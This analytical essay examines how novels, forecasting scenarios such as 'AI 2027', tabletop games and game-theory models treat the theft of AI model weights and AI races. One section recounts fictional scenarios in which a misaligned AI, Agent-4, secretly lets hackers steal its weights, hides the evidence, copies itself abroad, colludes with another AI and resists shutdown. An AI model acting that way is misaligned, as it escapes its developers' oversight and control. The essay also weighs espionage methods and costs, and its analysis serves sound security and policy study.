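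Senator Dan Quayle quoted Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman arguing for a bill to support American shipping said the novel probably had more impact than all the charts and graphs his side could assemble. Reagan read it to prepare for his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. In *The Good Guys Win*, a dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction, Griffin (2018) argues that novels played an essential part in forming his worldview. If so, Reagan was unusually open to a film like *WarGames*, and his reaction to it is a poor guide to how other presidents would respond.

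*Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) collects objections to the theory. David Sylvan points out that people who already held Clancy's views may have been drawn to his books, so politicians who cite him may not have changed their minds. Valerie Hudson doubts that public admissions of influence are enough evidence, since everyone has absorbed so many contradictory stories. She adds that a story helps to persuade colleagues only if they know it too, and recalls that the Pentagon had to arrange a screening of *The Battle of Algiers* in 2003 because so few officers had seen it. Kathleen Brennan notes that governments also influence fiction, citing the US Department of Defense's support for more than 800 feature films between 1911 and 2017.

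Sylvan's objection is a serious problem for the Clancy case. It matters less for *WarGames*, because there is no sign that Reagan chose the film out of an existing fear of hackers, and it left him with a question. Daniel and Musgrave accept that any single work probably has little influence across a whole population. They reply to their critics that they deliberately looked for influence at the top of government, where sceptics would least expect it.

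Fiction's influence can also do harm. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Fiction on the Future of War* (2019) suggests that John F. Kennedy's love of the James Bond novels contributed to his faith in covert operations, and so to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. It presents this as a fair assumption, but the fact that Kennedy liked Bond and approved the invasion doesn't show that the novels affected his decision.

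### Experiments on audiences

Experiments can address Sylvan's objection because researchers decide at random who sees the story. But they are somewhat less realistic, since a volunteer who has just watched a few clips is in a very different position from a president deciding policy.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment in 2018 on whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to their summary for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the respondents answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons, so that they had science fiction freshly in mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the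 weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The summary describes this effect as strong but gives no figure. The researchers could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so something else, such as an interest in technology, may explain why fans differed from everyone else. The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, although the reminder was very mild, since participants did not watch any films as part of the study.

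Other arguments seem to affect opinion more easily. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) describes a study in which public support for autonomous weapons rose when the researcher presented them as more necessary.

Calvert Jones and Celia Paris used a stronger treatment. They ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people, as they explain in their own article for Good Authority. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel ruling elite, and watched scenes from the film. Others saw no media before answering. Everyone then rated how justifiable various actions would be against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The online appendix to Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World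 and They Know It*, gives these averages for the three experiments combined, covering 550 people:

| Action | No media | *The Hunger Games* | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 | +5 (after rounding) |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

These shifts are small, and most participants still rated violence well below the middle of the scale. But the second and third experiments helped rule out simpler explanations. Violent scenes from the nonpolitical *Fast and Furious* films produced no significant rise in support for violent action. News reports and footage of real protests in Thailand also had little effect, although they showed police using tear gas and water cannon against crowds. In the third experiment, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated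 violent protest seven points higher than those who had seen the news. They also rated it five points higher than the group with no media, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The cyber-attack result matters most here because an activist might attack an AI company this way. It is also the least reliable increase in the table. The difference was nine points in the first experiment, six in the second and zero in the third. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction and make it easier for a small increase to count as significant. Their questions concerned unjust governments, and people may feel differently about a company. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that dystopian fiction alone would send anyone into the streets. They found no evidence for the common worry that it makes people more mistrustful of politics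 or more apathetic.

A full-length film can also teach people what an unfamiliar machine is. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed participants either a film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, as one would expect if fiction can substitute for experience.

None of these experiments used a story about outsiders capturing an AI system. They suggest that such a story could slightly change what its audience thinks is justified, perhaps more so among devoted fans. It is uncertain how long any change would last, or whether the people who guard AI systems would react as students do.

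### The dispute over fictional evidence

The best-known case against using such stories is a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. He noticed that people discussing the future of AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They knew the films were invented but still treated them as a starting point, as though they were examples from history.

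Yudkowsky's first objection is that a storyteller has to commit to one version of events, chosen because it makes a good story, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and divide the rest among several others. His second is that people who start from a vivid example tend to move too little away from it, so even someone arguing against *The Terminator* spends the discussion on robot armies and neglects possibilities no film has shown.

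Arithmetic supports the first objection. Each detail added to a plot makes it less likely to happen as written, even when the detail makes the story more convincing. If a plot about stealing an AI system needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance regardless of the others, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening.

August Cole and P. W. Singer weren't answering Yudkowsky, but their work goes against his view. They wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a future war between the United States and China, with endnotes on the real technologies behind the plot. They now promote "useful fiction", their term for stories written to help organisations think about future threats. In an essay, Singer points to a long record of fiction affecting the real world, from Jules Verne's submarine to the NATO soldiers who became fans of *Red Storm Rising*. Planners are more likely to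 finish a novel than a long report, and they may remember it better.

Cole and Singer also argue that a story can draw attention to a danger that experts are neglecting. According to an interview on their website from the subscriber newsletter SNS (2022), American security debate was mostly about counterinsurgency and terrorism when the project began. Many people hoped to persuade China to become a responsible partner, and even the Tom Clancy books had turned to plots about terrorists. A novel about war with China therefore went against the consensus, and rivalry with China has since become a central concern of American security policy.

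This is a point in their favour, but it is a single success that they chose themselves. A fair test would also count the invented wars that drew planners' attention to the wrong danger, and authors have little reason to keep that list. The endnotes in *Ghost Fleet* don't answer Yudkowsky either, because they can show that each weapon exists or is in development, but not that a war would unfold as the novel describes. Hudson sees *Ghost Fleet* as a story its authors used to promote a policy they favour. Brennan thinks that if officials really do absorb novels so uncritically, this is a reason to be cautious about writing more of them.

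Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against people who use a novel as evidence, as Quayle did with *Red Storm Rising*. It is much weaker against Reagan's response to *WarGames*. Reagan asked a general whether a break-in was possible, and people who knew the computers answered him. He did not conclude from the film itself that a teenager could start a nuclear war.

The same approach would work for a planner who has just read a novel about a stolen AI system, as long as someone with technical knowledge checks the answer. But the questions would still come from storytellers, who rarely write about a theft that nobody notices.

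## Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

To forecasters, a "scenario" is a story about the future, with specific dates, that its writers are prepared to defend. Like a novel, it has a plot and often invented companies, but the writers state their assumptions along the way so readers can dispute individual steps. In a tabletop exercise, the players decide how the story unfolds.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known scenario about advanced AI, and a theft of model weights is one of its turning points. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. Its writers worked out each period from the one before until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Supplements explain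 the reasoning behind the scenario's numbers.

The writers say they aimed for accuracy, and they planned to award prizes for the best rival scenarios. They consider the events up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because they could extend existing trends that far. After that, they think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In July 2025 they moved their median date a year and a half later for an AI that can do all the coding work of the best human engineers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

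### How China steals Agent-2

In the story, China steals the model to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, a system called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its training methods 50% faster than its researchers could alone. Until then, the worst loss the company could suffer was a leak of algorithmic secrets, but now a thief who copied the weights would get nearly the same speed-up. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research around DeepCent and sends most new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still falls behind on methods because its models are worse at helping with research.

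Chinese spies already routinely collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal, since they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server. China's hackers think they could steal them, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. If China's leadership takes Agent-1 now, it may never get a better model, but if it waits, the next one may be too secure to steal.

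China delays the theft. By January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on methods, and the company decides not to release it. In February OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the US government, whose officials are most interested in its ability to hack. The president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of a proposal to nationalise the company, and he only adds security requirements to a defence contract. China orders the theft before the requirements can make a difference.

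The thieves use the credentials of an employee with high-level access to the servers, who may be helping willingly, under threat or unknowingly. They copy the model in pieces from many machines at once, relying on speed more than secrecy, and finish in under two hours. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company alerts the White House. Russia is also trying to steal the model, but it started too late and has no spies in the right places.

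In *Security Forecast*, the supplement on security, Dean (2025) expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month, whereas in the story the company tells the White House almost at once. The prompt warning makes the plot tighter because the president can retaliate soon after the theft. If nobody noticed for a month, DeepCent would have that much longer to use the model before the United States responded.

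The president responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to the Tianwan site and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By May, OpenBrain's staff need security clearances. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and employees sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. One spy remains and sends secrets to Beijing until wiretaps expose the leak in August.

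The theft helps China catch up only partway. By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, and it is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But it has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and it runs experiments more slowly. Its AI systems make its work on methods 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The stolen model is also becoming outdated, since OpenBrain has built Agent-3 and is about to finish Agent-4. New export restrictions make chips harder for China to get.

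In *AI 2027*, the theft does its worst damage by making OpenBrain, the original owner, more reckless with its next model. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 has goals of its own and is working against the company, and asks to stop using it until they know more. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have paused with much less risk of falling behind. In the *Mission: Impossible* films, by contrast, everyone fears what the Entity would do for whoever got hold of it.

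China ends up with a stolen copy of an older model, while the US government gains influence over OpenBrain itself. The government draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to seize the data centres of smaller American companies and give them to OpenBrain. In October, after a whistleblower reveals the concerns about Agent-4, the government puts its own people on a committee that manages the company jointly with OpenBrain's executives. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

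### Levels and dates in the security forecast

Dean starts from RAND's five security levels, each matched to a type of attacker. The lowest is an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, and the highest is a state operation with up to $1 billion and about a thousand people. He rates the security of model weights and algorithmic secrets separately, because a company can guard one well and the other badly.

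To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking the past month's information by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. The company must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of that, which is about a paragraph of text. His forecast, written in April 2025, runs roughly as follows:

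| Period | US weights | Chinese weights | US secrets | Chinese secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Level 2, perhaps 3 at Google | Little investment in security | Fairly amateur attempts might succeed | Level 2 |
| 2026 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Below level 3 | Level 2 |
| Early to mid-2027 | Level 4, after the theft | Working towards level 5 | Far fewer people with access | Level 4 |
| Late 2027 | Level 5, a few months after China | Level 5 | Ahead of China again | Behind the US again |

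American secrets reach level 5 only in 2028.

The dates for securing the weights depend mostly on when a company has a reason to accept the inconvenience. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company work with the weights every day, so an insider could easily get at them. To reach level 3, the company must restrict the fast internet connections out of its data centres. He doubts it will do this until its models speed up research enough to make a lead worth protecting. China has a different motive because it fears American sabotage more than theft. It also has an easier task, since it has one large site to defend while American companies use many. Both countries need about a year and much government help to get from level 3 to level 5.

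Dean supports some of this with anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and that companies would need the government's help to reach level 5. The polls are useful evidence of what specialists think, although people who attend such workshops are probably more inclined than most to expect a theft.

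Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights. Dean says a thief needs to move about a million times less data to steal them, but his own figures, a kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes a month for weights, make it about two billion times less, which strengthens his point. No limit on internet traffic will stop a paragraph of text from getting out, and an employee can memorise one anyway. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get an important insight.

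The company's remaining option is to reduce the number of people who know the secrets. Dean expects about 2,000 employees to have wide access through 2026. He expects that number to fall to 200 and then to about 100 in 2027, as AI systems take over the research. He assumes that 0.5% of the staff with access are passing information to China, with a peak of 1% in 2026. The 0.5% figure is roughly the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project.

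At a rate of 1%, a group of 2,000 would contain about 20 people working for China. If each person's chance of being one of them were independent, a group of 200 would have only a 13% chance of containing none, and a group of 100 only a 37% chance. In Dean's forecast, the last American leak disappears when the group is cut from 200 people to 100. This could happen, but at a 1% rate it would take some luck. Screening and wiretaps, which his forecast also includes, would improve the odds.

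The Manhattan Project is a single case, and investigators can count only the spies they found. The forecast's dates for secrets depend heavily on this rate.

### One theft or several

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader in an online discussion called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially when it could also distil a model from its answers. One of the scenario's writers replied that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that whether to include one had been a toss-up. As he remembered it, they left it out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower to prepare, and because China would be only two or three months behind by then and so had less to gain.

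In the scenario's notes, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres after the theft. At the reduced speed, thieves would need more than three months to copy out Agent-3, which takes up about 10 terabytes. A top-priority state operation might still succeed, but US intelligence expects to spot the preparations.

The same researcher had since become less confident in this defence. Developers were moving towards smaller models that learn more of their abilities late in training, by trial and reward, and thieves might be able to compress a file more than the scenario allows. If compression shrank the file to a tenth of its size, three months of copying would become about nine days. He guessed that China would at least have stolen what the next model learned in that late training, and probably the full weights too. He also noted that OpenBrain builds only three main models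 before its security becomes good, so two thefts would mean losing most of them.

*AI 2027* has only one theft partly because AI advances so quickly in the story that an operation requiring months of preparation can happen only a few times before the situation changes. If progress were five times slower, which the writers consider plausible, ten months of events would take more than four years. China would have time to rebuild its spy network and try again, and OpenBrain would have time to reach level 5 before its most dangerous model existed. It is hard to tell which side would benefit more.

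The writer who took part in the discussion was also unsure about the scenario's assumption that the two countries' sabotage of each other's projects roughly cancels out. He thought that if attackers had the advantage, both sides might slow down considerably, and the story could change a lot. Some strategists hope that the threat of such sabotage would deter a race.

This exchange shows how a scenario should work. A reader disputed one assumption, the writers explained why they had made it, and someone else identified the technical conditions it depends on. The exchange also shows that readers lose information when writers have to choose a single plot. They see China steal one model and can't tell from the story that the writers thought a second theft almost as likely.

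### A theft that the AI permits

A more serious criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its hopeful ending, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after realising that it is working against the company. Agent-4 is better at hacking than any human and runs the company's network security, yet it does nothing to save itself. One reader objected that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network beforehand or let a competitor steal its weights. Kokotajlo has since admitted that this was a flaw and that a real Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist.

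AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back. China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, much as it does in *AI 2027*. In September, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain's researchers suspect it. It could smuggle its own weights out, but then it would have few computers to run on, no allies and no excuse if someone caught it. It knows that Chinese hackers often try to steal weights, so it lets their next attempt succeed and hides the evidence.

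Nobody at OpenBrain notices, and even the hackers don't know they had help. None of the six fictional plots described earlier has an undetected attack like this. The scenario can include one because readers learn what Agent-4 is planning.

DeepCent lets its own AI, Deep-1, study the stolen model, Agent-4. Deep-1 also has hidden goals, and the two systems agree to work together. China has Agent-4's weights but does not control it, and the theft turns out badly for China because being stolen was one of Agent-4's goals.

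The US president then orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and DeepCent freezes its copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already copied itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world. In November it publishes its own weights on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that Washington shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American power. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it.

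The US government offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. It also uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose AI seems more trustworthy. An Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Finally, the AI systems negotiate a settlement among themselves, and the governments sign a treaty without understanding everything in it.

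The plot is a lot like that of *Neuromancer*, where Wintermute also arranges to be freed by people who think they are working for themselves. AI Futures gives Agent-4 a more explicit motive, which is that training left it with goals its developers did not intend. But this is an assumption of the scenario, and a reader who doubts it has no reason to find the second theft plausible. The practical suggestion is more convincing, namely that a company that lets an AI system guard the network where its own weights are stored should have some independent way of checking that system's reports.

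The scenario's author says he thought the treaty might hold or collapse into war, and that he wrote the version where it holds largely because it was easier to work out. He was also surprised that his ending was so close to one in *AI 2027*, and could not say whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic.

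*Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a short story in which outsiders never compete for control of the AI system. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it disconnected from the internet. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs, then creates animated films and new technologies that the team sells while hiding their origin. By the time outsiders might have tried to seize Prometheus, the team is powerful enough to take over the world.

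The Omega Team succeeds because nobody outside knows that there is anything to steal. OpenBrain also tries to keep Agent-2 secret, but those who know about it include a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies. Tegmark's story depends on every member of the team staying loyal and discreet. Dean's estimate that one employee in 200 might be passing on secrets suggests that this is a lot to expect of any but a very small group. Still, the story illustrates that preventing capture is not always good for everyone else, since the group that keeps control of Prometheus ends up ruling people who never agreed to it.

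Each of these stories shows that a set of events can fit together. *AI 2027* shows that a theft could push a model's owner into taking more risks with its next model if spies have the right access, the stolen weights speed up a rival's research, and the owner fears losing its lead. This is valuable because readers may not have accepted it before, but a coherent story can still be very unlikely.

### What players choose

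In a tabletop exercise, different players decide what each party does. A player acting as China may choose not to steal a model that the organisers expected China to steal, and a player acting as a company may hand its model to the government without resisting. Such surprises are the main reason to run an exercise as well as write a scenario.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running games about AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), four teams typically play, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The organisers can add another company if there are more players. A full game takes four or five hours,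 and a shortened one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it shorter had not worked. He and his colleagues also built an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

This design suits a contest over an AI system fairly well because a government team sits at the same table as the company whose technology it might want, and the company can bargain with it, mislead it or turn to another government. Axios reports that the games suggest AI could develop in wildly different ways, which is a reason to be careful with any single storyline, including the one in *AI 2027*.

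Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can describe recurring patterns, but measuring how often players choose espionage, sabotage or nationalisation would require a log of every move in every game, along with the moves that the rules offered at the time. A player who sees "steal a rival's model" on a list of options is more likely to try it than one who has to think of it and persuade the facilitator that it could work. Intelligence Rising simulates a race to develop AI, so its players also arrive expecting to compete, and some of their competition must come from that premise.

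RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a different format, a discussion led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each exercise presents an acute crisis for American security that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and recommend a response.

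In the largest of these published series, *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a global pandemic. The danger comes from what people do with a model and doesn't require anyone to capture one, so the series is relevant here mainly because it shows who takes part in such exercises and on what scale.

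In RAND's format, the players act as American officials responding to a crisis that has already begun. These exercises can show how officials might respond to a theft, perhaps by taking over a company or sabotaging the thief's project, but not whether China would have stolen the model, because the organisers decide that in advance. The format also makes government action more likely, since the organisers ask the players what the government should do. A team playing OpenBrain's executives would have more reason to argue against nationalisation.

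AI Futures runs exercises that give players more sides to choose from, but it sometimes also fixes what those sides believe. One participant described a game in which the organisers made China highly competent and very worried that AI could destroy humanity, and told its player that American dominance in AI was also unacceptable. In an earlier game, the US government was the unusually worried and competent side, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development. Games with instructions like these can help show what a capable government could achieve, but they reveal little about what the real one would do. Players' temperaments also matter. After one game, someone involved thought China could have been bolder and wanted to play again to see whether it could win by pushing for a deal earlier.

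AI Futures uses its exercises in a somewhat circular way. About 25 of them helped to shape *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo took the later scenario, with its rapid upheaval and sudden treaty, more seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the group's games. But the same people write the scenarios and design the games, and many players have probably read the scenarios, so agreement between a game and a scenario may only reflect shared assumptions.

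A large series of games gives less evidence than its number of participants suggests. The 119 people in RAND's biology series played in ten groups, and people in the same group influence one another, so the series gives at most ten independent results. If a scenario is run four times and no group chooses to nationalise a company, similar groups might still do so about half the time (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is 53%). With ten groups the limit falls to 26%, and with 43 to 7%.

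Even that 7% would describe only how often similar players make a choice in the same game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says that it has run hundreds of simulations, which could measure players' habits quite precisely if the organisers kept the rules the same. Researchers would still have to infer how governments would behave from how players behave. Players don't risk losing an election or going to prison, and they have a few minutes to make a decision that a real intelligence service might prepare for years.

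## Formal models of theft, racing and sabotage

A formal model replaces the players in an exercise with a few numbers and calculates what each side would do if it always chose what was best for itself. Real governments and companies don't behave this way, but the result follows strictly from the assumptions. Anyone who rejects the result therefore has to find a wrong assumption, which is hard to do with a novel.

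### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. The model has no spies or thieves, though they are easy to add. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

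The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

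Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start at complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it already wins half the time, and each win now carries a 1% chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. With larger cuts, the added risk outweighs the gain. Both teams therefore stay at complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

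If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team always wins, and the average chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 1.2. The rival gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will undercut any safety level above 0.3 to get in front. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75, and the chance would have been 25%. But if the rival's capability were 0.5, the informed leader could choose complete safety. Knowing a rival's capability therefore raises the risk in a close race and lowers it in a lopsided one. When both teams know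 both capabilities, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities is 5 in 12, or about 42%.

The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other races:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

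Adding teams makes this race much more dangerous, and a thief who could not have built a competitive model may become an extra team by stealing one. The last column shows that when the teams are less hostile to each other and skill matters less, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Whether spying makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are and what they already knew. Real companies publish test results, so they always start with some knowledge of each other's capability.

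### Adding a spy and a thief

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider what happens when only one team spies, but their definitions are enough to work it out. In the earlier example of two ignorant teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, suppose one learns both teams' capabilities while its unsuspecting rival stays at complete safety. The spying team can also be completely safe when it is ahead, and it cuts just enough safety to win when it is slightly behind.

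If both teams spy and know it, they are back in the race where everyone knows everything. For that case, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which with two teams and *e* = 1 comes to half the average safety level. The results are:

| | Team's payoff | Rival's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
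| Only the team spies | 0.71 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Both spy | 0.29 | 0.29 | 42% |

Each team does better by spying, whatever the other does, but when both spy, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that rivals would struggle to stop spying on each other even if they all understood the danger.

The model can represent theft as a jump in the thief's capability. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.6, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. A theft then cuts its lead to 0.2. If the leader finds out, it must cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. If it doesn't find out, it stays at 0.6, and the thief wins with a safety level just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster is about 60%.

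In this example the owner keeps its lead by detecting the theft, but everyone else is in more danger. Roughly the same thing happens to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. The result depends on the owner having no other way to respond. A real owner could improve its security or ask its government to retaliate, and one that expected thefts might have trusted its lead less from the start.

A stolen AI may also be riskier in the thief's hands than in the owner's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe only while its "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built or used, stays below its "safety range", the most capable AI it could handle safely. Theft raises the thief's capability frontier immediately, but its safety range stays the same unless it also steals the owner's safety research and has people who understand that research.

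### When rivals can respond

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make one choice and never see how it affects a rival's behaviour. Firms that interact repeatedly can agree to slow down, and to speed up again if one cheats. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and either firm could cause a disaster that harms both. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

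This result is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models describe different situations. In a single round, a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Over many rounds, it can also use the information to detect when the rival breaks an agreement. Spying on a rival's progress could therefore help hold an agreement together, although stealing the rival's model would not.

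*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines one way that a company can cheat on a deal. Rivals see a model's capabilities only when the company deploys it, some time after building it. A longer lag lets the company build a larger lead before anyone reacts, and makes breaking the deal more tempting. A spy inside the company shortens the lag for whoever receives the spy's reports.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Participants took their opponent's previous choices into account, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If governments reacted in the same way, a successful theft would calm the thief, who would no longer be so far behind, but make the owner more nervous. However, the participants were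 playing an idealised game and did not face the stakes that governments would.

### Deciding whether to steal

A possible thief can weigh the decision with one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the theft succeeds, *V* the value of the lead it would gain, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance that the victim identifies the thief and retaliates, and *R* the harm from retaliation. The theft is worth attempting if:

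*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *R*

Of these five quantities, *V* is the easiest to estimate when the thief has no frontier model. Such a thief could download an open-weight model for free, so the gain from stealing the best closed model is only the difference between the two. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, compared the two kinds of model between January and late May 2026 and found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind. From past trends, Epoch estimates that frontier models improve by about 14 to 15 points a year on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, so four months of progress is worth about 5 points.

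Epoch AI directly measured a larger gap of 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how Epoch defines catching up. For its four-month figure, Epoch counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the difference between their scores could be statistical noise. If the open model has to score higher, the lag becomes six months, which corresponds to about 7 points.

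Suppose, as an invented example, that a theft has a 40% chance of success and that the thief loses the equivalent of half a point by attempting it. The victim has a 50% chance of identifying the thief, who would then lose 4 points to retaliation. With a 5-point lead, the expected gain is 2 points and the expected loss is 2.5, so the theft is not worthwhile. With an 8-point lead, the expected gain rises to 3.2 points and the theft is worthwhile. If the thief would lose only 2 points to retaliation, the theft is worthwhile in both cases.

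The calculation also assumes that every point is worth the same, which is unlikely. A criminal may gain nothing from a better model until one can break into a bank, and then be willing to pay a great deal for the last point.

### What raises and lowers the value of stolen weights

The lead can be much larger than published scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the lag would be closer to eight months, or about 10 points. If a company had finished its model three months before release, the lead would grow by another 3 to 4 points.

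An unreleased model is also worth stealing because outsiders have no easier way to copy or use it. A rival can't distil the model without seeing its answers, and nobody can use it through a false account.

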